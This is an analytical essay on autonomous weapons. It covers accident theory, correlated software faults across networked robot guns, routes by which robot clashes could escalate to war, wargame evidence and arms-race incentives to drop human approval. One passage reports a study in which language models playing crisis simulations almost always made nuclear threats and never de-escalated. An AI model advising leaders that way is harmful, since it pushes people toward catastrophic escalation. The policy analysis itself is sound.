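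All of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each failure was minor and preventable, but the combination would have been almost impossible to predict.

Scharre applies the theory to weapons and points out that they face a danger power plants don't, which is an enemy trying to make them fail. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory well because it took interference, a misunderstood setting and an aircraft in the wrong place. The Tornado is a weaker example because the military already knew that its identification system worked badly and could have fixed it.

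Most of today's armed robots fit the theory even less well. A remotely controlled Droid TW is a fairly simple machine, and its operator can stop after any burst. Linking many robots through shared software makes the system more complex, and removing human approval makes it more tightly coupled. Doing both would bring infantry robots much closer to the kind of system Perrow described.

Some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the 40 years that followed, it lost only one submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre thinks such standards would be effectively impossible to enforce for every autonomous weapon in every country. Cheap robots that may be destroyed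 within a month are especially unlikely to be inspected as strictly as submarines.

The theory is also of limited use to an army deciding whether to buy a weapon. An accident that is inevitable "sooner or later" might happen next week or in 200 years. The army needs to know roughly how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be.

### The time it takes to stop a weapon

Scharre's main argument concerns how much harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's power, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long it takes somebody to intervene. A person who must approve every attack may fail to prevent the first mistake but can refuse to approve the next. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

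The American HARM missile and the Harpy both home in on radar signals. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same sensor fault, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. Each can hit only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake several times in one flight.

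Nobody seems to have been able to intervene in a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Investigators found video cameras and a cheap commercial computer in the wreckage, but no antenna for contact with an operator. The software had probably picked out propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

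This is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than there is for the V2U or the Kargu-2, because no operator could have been watching through the camera of a drone with no antenna. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. But the technical details come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and the propane tanks are only their best guess at the target.

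According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a building near the petrol station, so its mistake was probably one of navigation rather than misidentification. A human pilot might have hit the same building, and the decision to attack a petrol station in a city endangered civilians however the drones were guided. But a pilot with a working video link would at least have had a chance to turn away. Scharre describes an American crew over Serbia in 1999 who were guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar when they recognised the outline of a church. With three seconds left, they steered the weapon into an empty field.

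### Two hundred guns with the same fault

If many weapons share a flaw, the danger is greater than the damage any one of them could do. Scharre argues that thousands of identical machines might all make exactly the same mistake, which is extremely unlikely among thousands of soldiers. An army therefore has to consider how much harm all its weapons of one type could do together before anyone stopped them.

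Suppose an army links 200 robot guns, and each assesses 100 harmless people and objects a day, such as farmers, tractors and friendly soldiers. If the software mistakes 0.1 percent of these 20,000 for targets, it makes 20 errors a day. A faulty update then raises the error rate to 5 percent on every gun, or 1,000 errors a day. If the errors are spread evenly over the day and nobody notices the fault for three hours, the guns will have mistaken about 125 harmless people and objects for targets.

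If only one gun had received the update, it would have made fewer than one error on average in those three hours. Installing the update on all 200 guns multiplies the expected errors by 200. An army could reduce this risk by installing each update on ten guns first, which would limit the expected errors in three hours to about six. A network also makes repairs easier, because one correction can reach all 200 guns at once, whereas mechanics would have to inspect the pins in 48 South African cannons one by one.

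Suppose there are also 50 real targets a day and the software detects 95 percent of them, or 47.5 on average.

| | 0.1% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects flagged per day | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless objects flagged in three hours | 2.5 | 125 |
| Real targets flagged per day | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of flagged objects that are harmless | 30% | 95% |

Even before the faulty update, about 30 percent of the objects that the software flags as targets are harmless. The software wrongly flags only about 0.1 percent of harmless objects, but there are 400 harmless objects for every real target. To reduce the harmless share of flagged objects to 5 percent, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.0125 percent, one-eighth of its original level.

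In a quieter place, a larger share of the objects flagged by the same software would be harmless. With only five real targets a day, the share would be about 81 percent. On a peaceful border with no real targets, it would be 100 percent. A gun that performs acceptably in a major battle could therefore be dangerous on a tense border where nobody is fighting yet. Coyle made essentially the same complaint about the Patriot.

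The numbers are invented, and real errors would probably not be spread so evenly. Software might identify almost everything correctly but wrongly flag every tractor of a particular model, or fail only in fog. A wrong identification also doesn't always lead to a death, because the gun may miss or an operator may refuse to approve the shot.

Operators could also notice the fault. Someone in charge of six guns would normally see a false alarm about once every 40 hours. After the faulty update, they would see one about every 48 minutes. An attentive operator would probably become suspicious well within three hours, though automation bias could delay this. If the guns fired without approval, the first sign of trouble might be a radio report of casualties.

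### Do soldiers make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point to many mistakes by people. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and was in good condition, and the investigation is ongoing. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the war with Iran.

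The Kuwaiti case also complicates Scharre's point about repeated errors. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets, whose crews ejected safely. A human in the loop can make the same mistake several times before anyone intervenes. Many soldiers can also share an error if they receive the same bad order or training, as Patriot crews did. Still, one pilot's confusion does not spread to every other pilot in the air force at the same moment.

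Robots do have one clear advantage, which is that a robot can hold its fire and the army loses only a machine if that turns out to be a mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, and people who expect to die in seconds have little reason to wait for more evidence. However, this advantage comes from moving people out of danger, so a remotely operated robot has it too. It also depends on the robot's instructions. Scharre considers a setting in which a robot that has lost contact may use limited force to defend itself. A robot protecting a trench full of soldiers would also have a good reason to shoot quickly.

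One robot with a machine gun can do much less harm than a missile battery. Scharre similarly compares a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of weapons with a small drone carrying a pistol. But a gun can still do terrible damage when people are close to it. The South African cannon killed nine people in one burst, three times as many as the two Patriot shootdowns combined, though its explosive shells were far more powerful than rifle bullets. Armies are also likely to buy many more gun robots than missile batteries.

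Scharre doubts that armies need fully autonomous weapons against people. He argues that attackers on foot move slowly enough that a defender loses little by waiting for human approval. That seems right for an assault across open ground, but less so for a close gunfight.

No public data appear to compare the error rates of soldiers and autonomous weapons doing the same job in the same conditions. The West Point experiment measured how people responded to a simulated algorithm's advice, and the reported test of autonomous drones near Bakhmut did not compare them with human pilots attacking the same area. Accident reports cannot supply these rates, because armies investigate the friendly aircraft that crews shoot down but seldom count the thousands that crews correctly leave alone.

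A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, with a realistic mix of harmless objects and real targets. It would count missed targets as well as wrong identifications, because a weapon that never fired would avoid shooting civilians but miss every target. It should also test people working with software, a combination Scharre expects to do better than either alone. Even if the software made fewer mistakes on average, the army would still need to know whether those mistakes happened one at a time or all at once.

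### What testing can establish

Testing can show how a particular version of a weapon performs in particular conditions. If the software assessed about 3,000 harmless objects without an error, the army could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 0.1 percent. Showing that the rate was below 0.0125 percent, with the same confidence, would take about 24,000 assessments without an error. Both results assume that the tests are a random sample of what the gun will meet in battle, which thousands of pictures of the same tractor on a sunny day would not be.

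No test can cover every situation. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Scharre cites estimates that very rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. A million lines would still contain 100 to 500 errors, and although most may be harmless, nobody can be sure which ones.

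An enemy makes test results less reliable because it can look for conditions that the testers did not try. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that developers can measure the weaknesses of a fixed system before anyone uses it, but those results may no longer apply if the software keeps learning after deployment. Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the same problem, so an army that updates its guns every week would have to repeat at least some of its tests every week.

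Expert judgement is a poor substitute for data on rare accidents. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights among NASA's engineers to 1 in 100,000 among its managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 flights later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

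Testing how quickly people can stop a fault is easier than predicting every fault. An army could secretly give its 200 guns a faulty update during an exercise with no live ammunition, and time how long the crews took to notice it and shut the guns down. If the crews needed ten minutes instead of three hours, the expected number of wrong identifications would fall from 125 to about seven.

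## Can a clash between armed robots start or widen a war?

Seven misidentifications in ten minutes might go almost unnoticed on a battlefield, but on a quiet border, just one could lead a state that wanted no fight to fire the first shots at a neighbour's patrol. Whether war followed would depend on how the neighbour's weapons reacted in the next few seconds and how both governments reacted over the next few days.

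A clash between armed robots could start or grow in four ways. Automated weapons could keep returning each other's fire. A government could mistake an accident for an attack. Machines could miss a signal that soldiers would have understood. Leaders could also use force more readily because none of their soldiers would be at risk. Each of these needs different conditions, so they may not all be realistic in the same situation.

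### Robots answering each other's fire

The idea of a flash war comes from flash crashes on stock markets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) cites the accusation that trading algorithms cause such crashes by responding to each other's sales with more sales, so quickly that people understand what is happening only when it is over. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that the price of an important futures contract stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Two opposing armies have no shared system that could pause both sides' weapons.

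A flash war can happen only if both sides have weapons that are allowed to fire without human approval, and each side's response triggers the other side's weapons to fire again. The fighting must also draw in new weapons faster than people can hold them back. Otherwise it ends when the robots on the spot are destroyed or out of ammunition.

Escalation can be modeled like an epidemic. Suppose each attack provokes an average of *R* further attacks. If *R* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) attacks, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1.5 and each round of replies takes 10 seconds, about 170 attacks will have occurred after 100 seconds.

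A few gun robots with a range of only a kilometre or two could not keep *R* above 1 for long, because they would soon run out of targets. An orchestration layer could keep it there if it is allowed to send drones or mortar fire against every new target it detects. An army that fears losing close-range duels while its operators deliberate could therefore let the guns return fire by themselves but require a person's approval before the network brings in other weapons.

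Leys also worries that an army can't be sure when its own weapons would fire first. They might malfunction, or their software might adopt an early-strike strategy that no commander had foreseen. He compares this to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, whose games against itself seemed to experts to come "from an alternate dimension". The comparison is loose, since a gun robot that detects and tracks people has far less room to invent strategies. Leys argues more convincingly that armies have a reason to make their weapons less predictable, because a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy to outwit.

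The most direct evidence for this route comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game can show that this is plausible but not how often it would happen. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios.

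### An accident that looks like an attack

This route needs only one automated weapon. The weapon must cause harm that nobody ordered, its owner must fail to explain this in time, and the victim's government must either believe the attack was deliberate or feel obliged to respond anyway.

Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state has trouble signalling that an event was an accident when software is involved, and that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. A state that had attacked on purpose would also blame the software. The Defense Science Board suggested fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" that records why they acted, but Leys describes a clash that destroys both sides' weapons and their records. Even if the records survived, an army might not want to show a rival how its weapons choose targets.

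Automated defences can also cause escalation, even though their owner may regard a response as purely protective. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that American and Chinese experts have warned about defensive systems that react automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before officials had worked out what had happened. The experts were thinking mainly of cyberattacks, but a robot that returns fire at a border poses the same problem.

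Doubt about the cause can also help to end a crisis. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians, and Moscow says the targeting software may have malfunctioned, which nobody can check. Turkey wants its American ally to strike back, but the possible malfunction gives Washington a respectable reason not to, since there may be no one to blame.

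Blaming the software works only for a government that wants to avoid escalation. Leys himself cites a study in which people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for harm when an autonomous weapon caused it. An angry public may not accept that excuse from a neighbouring country, especially after a second incident.

### Signals that machines miss or garble

During a crisis, militaries communicate partly through what they do. A patrol stops short of a line, a crew turns its gun away, or a ship fires across another's bow. These signals can calm a situation only if the other side notices and understands them before shooting. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. This seems likely for infantry robots, because software that sorts objects into threats and non-threats may have no category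 for an armed patrol that has deliberately stopped.

Machines may also be a poor way to send signals. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, but a real opponent might not notice the change. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

Leys's reason for this goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. The American troops in South Korea could not stop a mass invasion by themselves, but if they died in one, the United States could hardly stay out of the war. Robots can't "die heroically", so replacing the troops with robotic sentries might make South Korea doubt America's commitment. RAND's game suggests instead that allies may not see the replacement of crewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment. The question remains open, since Leys argues from theory and RAND's result comes from a single game.

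A machine that has lost contact can fail to receive word that the fighting is over. Leys imagines a war in which the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that nobody can contact sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. Infantry robots are less likely to cause this kind of disaster because their batteries run down. But a gun robot that switches on only when something moves could still be able to fire days after a truce begins.

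### Force without soldiers at risk

The fourth route assumes that leaders avoid some military operations because they fear losing soldiers, that robots reduce this fear enough to change their minds, and that some of the extra operations escalate. It doesn't require any malfunction or misunderstanding.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes offensive war politically easier. Small conflicts between equally strong states would become more likely, and any of them could expand. A strong state attacking a weak one would face less opposition at home. Remotely controlled robots would have much the same effect, since none of this requires especially intelligent machines.

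Horowitz adds that dictators might be keener on robots than elected leaders are, because they often distrust the army. Soldiers can turn their weapons on the regime. With robots, a dictator could instead rely on a small group of loyalists operating many machines from a few central posts.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation also tested public opinion in Russia and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a proposed military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence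 against the idea that robots make war popular. But a leader who worries about soldiers dying a year into a war may think differently from a member of the public answering a survey before it starts.

Robots could also discourage attacks by helping defenders. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) describes this optimistic view but finds the pessimistic one more convincing, because AI will strengthen attackers too and because politicians may gamble on wars that seem to destroy only machines.

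### A clash between two border patrols

Suppose two states, East and West, dispute a valley where nobody is fighting. Each has replaced its foot patrols with three gun robots that are allowed to respond to an attack without human approval, and each has linked its robots to drones further back. One foggy night, jamming disrupts a Western robot's navigation and it crosses the line between the two sides. The table lists the events of the clash that follows, timed in minutes and seconds from the crossing.

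| Time | Event | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Both governments let their robots respond to attacks without approval | They could require approval, or keep the robots out of each other's range |
| 0:00 | The Western robot strays 80 metres into Eastern territory | Its operator could halt it, if the link works |
| 0:40 | An Eastern robot plays a recorded warning, which the Western robot's software cannot interpret | The Eastern operator could telephone the Western post |
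| 1:10 | The Western robot turns its turret to scan the area. The Eastern robot's software classifies this as an attack and fires | An operator with the final say could see that the Western robot had not fired |
| 1:11–1:20 | The patrols exchange fire and wreck four of the six robots | Nobody can react in time |
| 1:30 | The Eastern network traces the Western robots' radio signals to a control post and sends a loitering munition | An Eastern officer has three minutes to call it off |
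| 4:30 | The munition kills two Western soldiers at the post | Nobody can undo this |
| 20:00 | A Western commander prepares to shell the Eastern side | The commander could wait, or a superior could forbid it |
| Next morning | Each government believes that the other attacked first | Leaders could talk, compare recordings and pull back |

For ten seconds the clash moves too fast for people to intervene, and only machines are destroyed in that time. The two soldiers die because the network also had permission to attack the control post, and an officer had three minutes to stop that attack. If East had required human approval for the munition, the clash would probably have ended with four wrecked robots and angry statements from both sides.

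By morning, each government can honestly say that the other side started it. East says an armed robot crossed the border, ignored a warning and aimed its gun, while West says its robot got lost and East opened fire. They have time to investigate, but two families are in mourning, and the Western robot's records may have burned with it.

Soldiers might have handled the same wrong turn better or worse than the robots did. Two foot patrols could have shouted at each other and gone home, but a frightened soldier could also have fired into the fog and killed somebody in the first minute, which the robots did not do.

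### Losing a robot and losing a crew

The best experimental evidence suggests that people respond to the loss of a machine with restraint. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams playing US military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

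All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. Two of the three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies. The teams that lost a drone made jokes, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. These teams still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future drones and a show of force. One team threatened strikes if there was another attack.

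Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, the chance of random assignment putting all three in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They preferred milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

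Real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard. These cases are suggestive but aren't controlled comparisons. The jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and Russia may have been losing patience.

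The main weakness of this evidence for armed robots is that the experiment covered attacks on machines, and nobody in it had to respond to a machine that had killed people. Replacing one side's soldiers with robots does not protect the people on the other side. In the border example, East might well have tolerated the loss of two robots, but West lost two soldiers, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that West would be much angrier.

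Restraint after a loss can also invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect little retaliation. Repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) therefore concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate.

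Leys expected something similar in 2018. In his scenario, an American fighter patrols over the South China Sea with autonomous escorts, and one escort rams a Chinese drone to protect the pilot. Both countries would probably react more calmly than if a pilot had died, but they would also send more uncrewed patrols. He concluded that autonomous weapons might make such crises "more likely but less dangerous".

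Whether that is an improvement depends on how often clashes happen and how likely each one is to lead to serious retaliation. Suppose crewed patrols on a border have four clashes a year, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to serious retaliation. That makes one serious retaliation every five years on average. Suppose robots triple the number of clashes to 12 but cut the chance to 1 percent each, which makes roughly one serious retaliation every eight years. If one of those 12 clashes kills somebody, and a death raises the chance to 10 percent, the average returns to about one every five years.

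### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised one nuclear-armed state during a dispute with another over a small ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that the rival had such AI. The organisers fixed the rival's moves in advance so that the crisis worsened in each of the three rounds, whatever the players did.

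In the opening round, players who knew the rival's capabilities and players who did not chose equally forceful responses on average, and most combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. But the groups probed the rival differently, with medium-strength actions making up 60 percent of choices among players who did not know its capabilities and 36 percent among those who did. After large conventional attacks in the final round, the players who lacked this knowledge retaliated significantly harder, though without using nuclear weapons. Some argued that escalating would persuade the rival to back down. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

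CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is weak, because both groups faced a rival with AI and there was no group without it for comparison. With 29 players, the games could also have missed a small or moderate difference. The finding about uncertainty is more useful, because it suggests that governments may strike harder when they don't know what a rival's software can do, which would often be the case with armed robots.

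The games also didn't test a flash war, because people made every decision. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. That is probably true, but two robot patrols could still start shooting if a local commander on each side had switched on automatic return fire.

### Why robots may not start a major war

The broadest sceptical argument comes from *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette, Mueller and colleagues, which RAND summarised in November 2025. It considers whether AI could shift the balance of power, tempt a state to attack before a rival gets stronger, make aggression easier, cause social upheaval that leaders try to redirect into conflict abroad, cause accidents, or give leaders bad advice. The researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders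 usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight also reduce the risk.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is less confident in either direction. He writes mostly about nuclear forces, but several of his arguments apply to armed robots too. Armies want weapons that work, which rules out weapons that start unwanted fights. Leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict grows. Software might prevent some of the deadly mistakes that tired, angry and badly trained people make. Faster detection could also slow a crisis by giving a commander more time to decide.

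He also explains why these protections may fail for a while. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it about right only with experience. The danger is greatest when armies are enthusiastic enough to deploy systems that are still unreliable. Ukrainian ground-robot commanders who doubt that a machine could tell friend from foe have passed that stage or never went through it, but a peacetime army that has seen the robots only in demonstrations could still trust them too much.

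Horowitz acknowledges that nobody has the evidence to settle the question. Researchers can make a logical case for either side, but militaries have not used AI long enough for anyone to know which is right.

The sceptics are persuasive about deliberate decisions to start a major war. The shootdowns of 2015 and 2019 brought limited retaliation or none, and did not set off a war between the countries involved. But their argument depends on leaders knowing accurately what happened before they have to respond. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

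Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a CNN report of 18 September 2026 about false AI intelligence concerning a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, and treats the incident as a warning about relying on a human in the loop. Biddle (2026) makes a stronger claim in the title *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The incident involved intelligence rather than an armed robot, so it is not evidence for a flash war. It does weaken the assumption that human oversight will catch a machine's mistake, because a person given false information can decide carefully and still be wrong.

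### Robots in a war that has already begun

Ukraine has more experience with armed ground robots than any other country, but it offers little evidence about how a war might start, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when the robots arrived. When two machine-gun robots attacked a house near Dobropillya, the Russian government did not have to decide whether this meant war. After the same attack on a peaceful border, it would have had to decide within hours.

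The war in Ukraine has not shown whether ground robots could set off a flash war, because people there still approve the shots that ground robots fire. Even if fights between remotely controlled robots became common and stayed small, they would provide almost no evidence about how fights would unfold between robots that return fire automatically.

The war offers some evidence about whether robots make it politically easier to use force. Russia has kept attacking despite making small gains for enormous losses, many of them caused by drones. Infobae suggests that those losses should discourage other would-be invaders, but fear of casualties evidently does not restrain every government much. Robots would do little to make such a government more willing to attack. They would matter more to governments that do worry about casualties and might send a robot patrol where they would not have sent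 soldiers.

Shootdowns between countries that are not at war with each other are a better test of how a crisis starts. Two other incidents, both in 2016, show the same contrast between people and machines. Leys notes that Iran's detention of ten US Navy sailors in January caused an outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of a Navy underwater drone in December drew little public reaction. But again, neither incident involved a machine that had killed somebody.

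### Local, regional and nuclear escalation

A local exchange of fire is the easiest outcome to imagine. It could start without anyone intending it, because it needs only two patrols within range, automatic return fire and one mistake. Armies could build everything in the border example with technology that exists or nearly exists. Such an exchange could destroy every robot in a valley in under a minute without affecting the next valley.

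For a clash to become a regional war, more forces have to join it, and today people decide whether to commit them. Commanders order artillery or aircraft into action, and governments send reinforcements or call on allies. A network allowed to take some of these steps by itself would remove some of those human decisions. Alliances could spread a clash too, as in Leys's scenario of the Turkish jet, though they also involve governments that have reasons to calm things down.

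Nuclear weapons may make smaller robot wars more likely and large ones less likely, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. If two countries are confident that neither would risk a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a limited one. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces the idea to the 1950s and quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's warning of a "spate of smaller wars". Robots could make a limited attack more tempting because it would seem likely to bring few losses as well as little nuclear risk. Keeping the war limited would then depend on both countries agreeing on where the limits are.

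Horowitz describes how a fast conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces. A government that feared losing within hours might prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let local commanders launch without further orders. How much it worried would depend on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country confident in that ability has little reason to automate anything dangerous. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. But nuclear-armed states have always planned for conventional wars that go badly, so a quick defeat might not catch them unprepared.

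The standard cautionary example about machines and nuclear war is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the alarm on, but he judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead. The system did not use machine learning, and one person was able to stop the error from spreading.

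Software that advises leaders might make escalation more likely. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports on a King's College study in which three language models playing against each other nearly always made nuclear threats and never chose to de-escalate.

An infantry robot's machine gun cannot threaten a missile submarine, and several people would have to make bad decisions before a border clash put nuclear forces on alert. The risk of nuclear escalation is higher if conventional and nuclear forces share radars, satellites or command networks. An automated network that attacked a radar for guiding drones might also disable the system that detects nuclear missiles.

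## Is there an arms race in autonomous weapons, and does it weaken safeguards?

A government may know that an automated network could hit a nuclear warning radar by mistake and still let it attack without human approval, because it fears that a rival has already done the same. That fear could push both sides to give up testing and human control that each would rather keep. People often call this an arms race, though most of the weapons armies routinely buy are not part of one.

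### Telling an arms race from ordinary modernisation

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressures. The states are also roughly equal in strength and shape their foreign and defence policies largely around each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and as much as 25. Britain and Germany had such a race in warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later had one in nuclear weapons.

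Suppose two neighbouring armies replace their truck drivers with robots in the same year because neither can find enough recruits. Both are modernising, but this is not an arms race, because neither is reacting to the other.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on strength and rivalry, but argues that military AI does not meet the condition on spending. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that learns to use the technology best gains the advantage.

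His argument is weaker for armed robots than for AI in general. He compares AI to electricity, which has many uses and is not itself a weapon, but a robot with a machine gun is a weapon. Low spending is also less reassuring when the weapons are cheap. At the price of a Droid TW, an army could buy 10,000 robots for about $300 million, which is a small share of a large military power's budget but would buy enough robots to worry its neighbours.

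Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma and warns of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more to keep up and neither gains an advantage. He compares this to poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either army gaining much.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. They are almost certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, because armies can test weapons in combat and other governments then want the weapons that work. They expect the competition to intensify, but they call the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

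Kempkey and colleagues are concerned mainly because arms races between established rivals have often come before wars, and the United States and China are established rivals. That pattern doesn't prove that the weapons caused the wars, since states that expect to fight also buy more weapons. On the other hand, cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, and if new weapons favour the defender, neither side gains much by striking first. Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the spending may be modernisation that would have happened anyway. They judge only whether the risk goes up or down and do not estimate by how much.

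### Why rivals might both drop human approval

The duel between two robot guns shows how competitive pressure could weaken safeguards even if spending stays low. When the guns were equal and each took an average of 4 seconds to disable the other, a side that waited 3 seconds for approval won 24 percent of the time against one that did not wait.

Suppose East and West each decide whether their robots need human approval. Dropping approval leads to more mistakes, such as shooting a farmer or a friendly patrol. Let *a* be how much of its chance of winning a side would give up to avoid making those extra mistakes, so that 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The table shows what each side gets.

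| | West keeps approval | West drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **East keeps approval** | East 0.50, West 0.50 | East 0.24, West 0.76 − *a* |
| **East drops approval** | East 0.76 − *a*, West 0.24 | East 0.50 − *a*, West 0.50 − *a* |

Dropping approval changes East's result from 0.50 to 0.76 − *a* if West keeps approval, and from 0.24 to 0.50 − *a* if West drops it. East gains 0.26 − *a* in both cases, so it does better by dropping approval as long as *a* is below about 0.26. West faces the same choice.

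Both sides therefore drop approval and get 0.50 − *a* each, or 0.40 if *a* is 0.10. If both had kept approval, each would have got 0.50. Neither gains an advantage in the duel, and both have more accidents. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The temptation to drop approval depends heavily on how quickly the guns can disable each other. If each gun needed 30 seconds on average, a 3-second wait would lower a side's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points, and both sides would keep approval if *a* were above 0.05. If each gun needed only 1 second on average, both sides would drop approval unless *a* were above 0.48.

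Governments may also differ in how much they mind accidents. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, even bad ones. Suppose accidents lower West's payoff by only 0.05 but East's by 0.40. West drops approval and gets 0.71. East gets 0.24 if it keeps approval but only 0.10 if it copies West, so it would do better to rely on sensors and cover.

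### What could make restraint worthwhile

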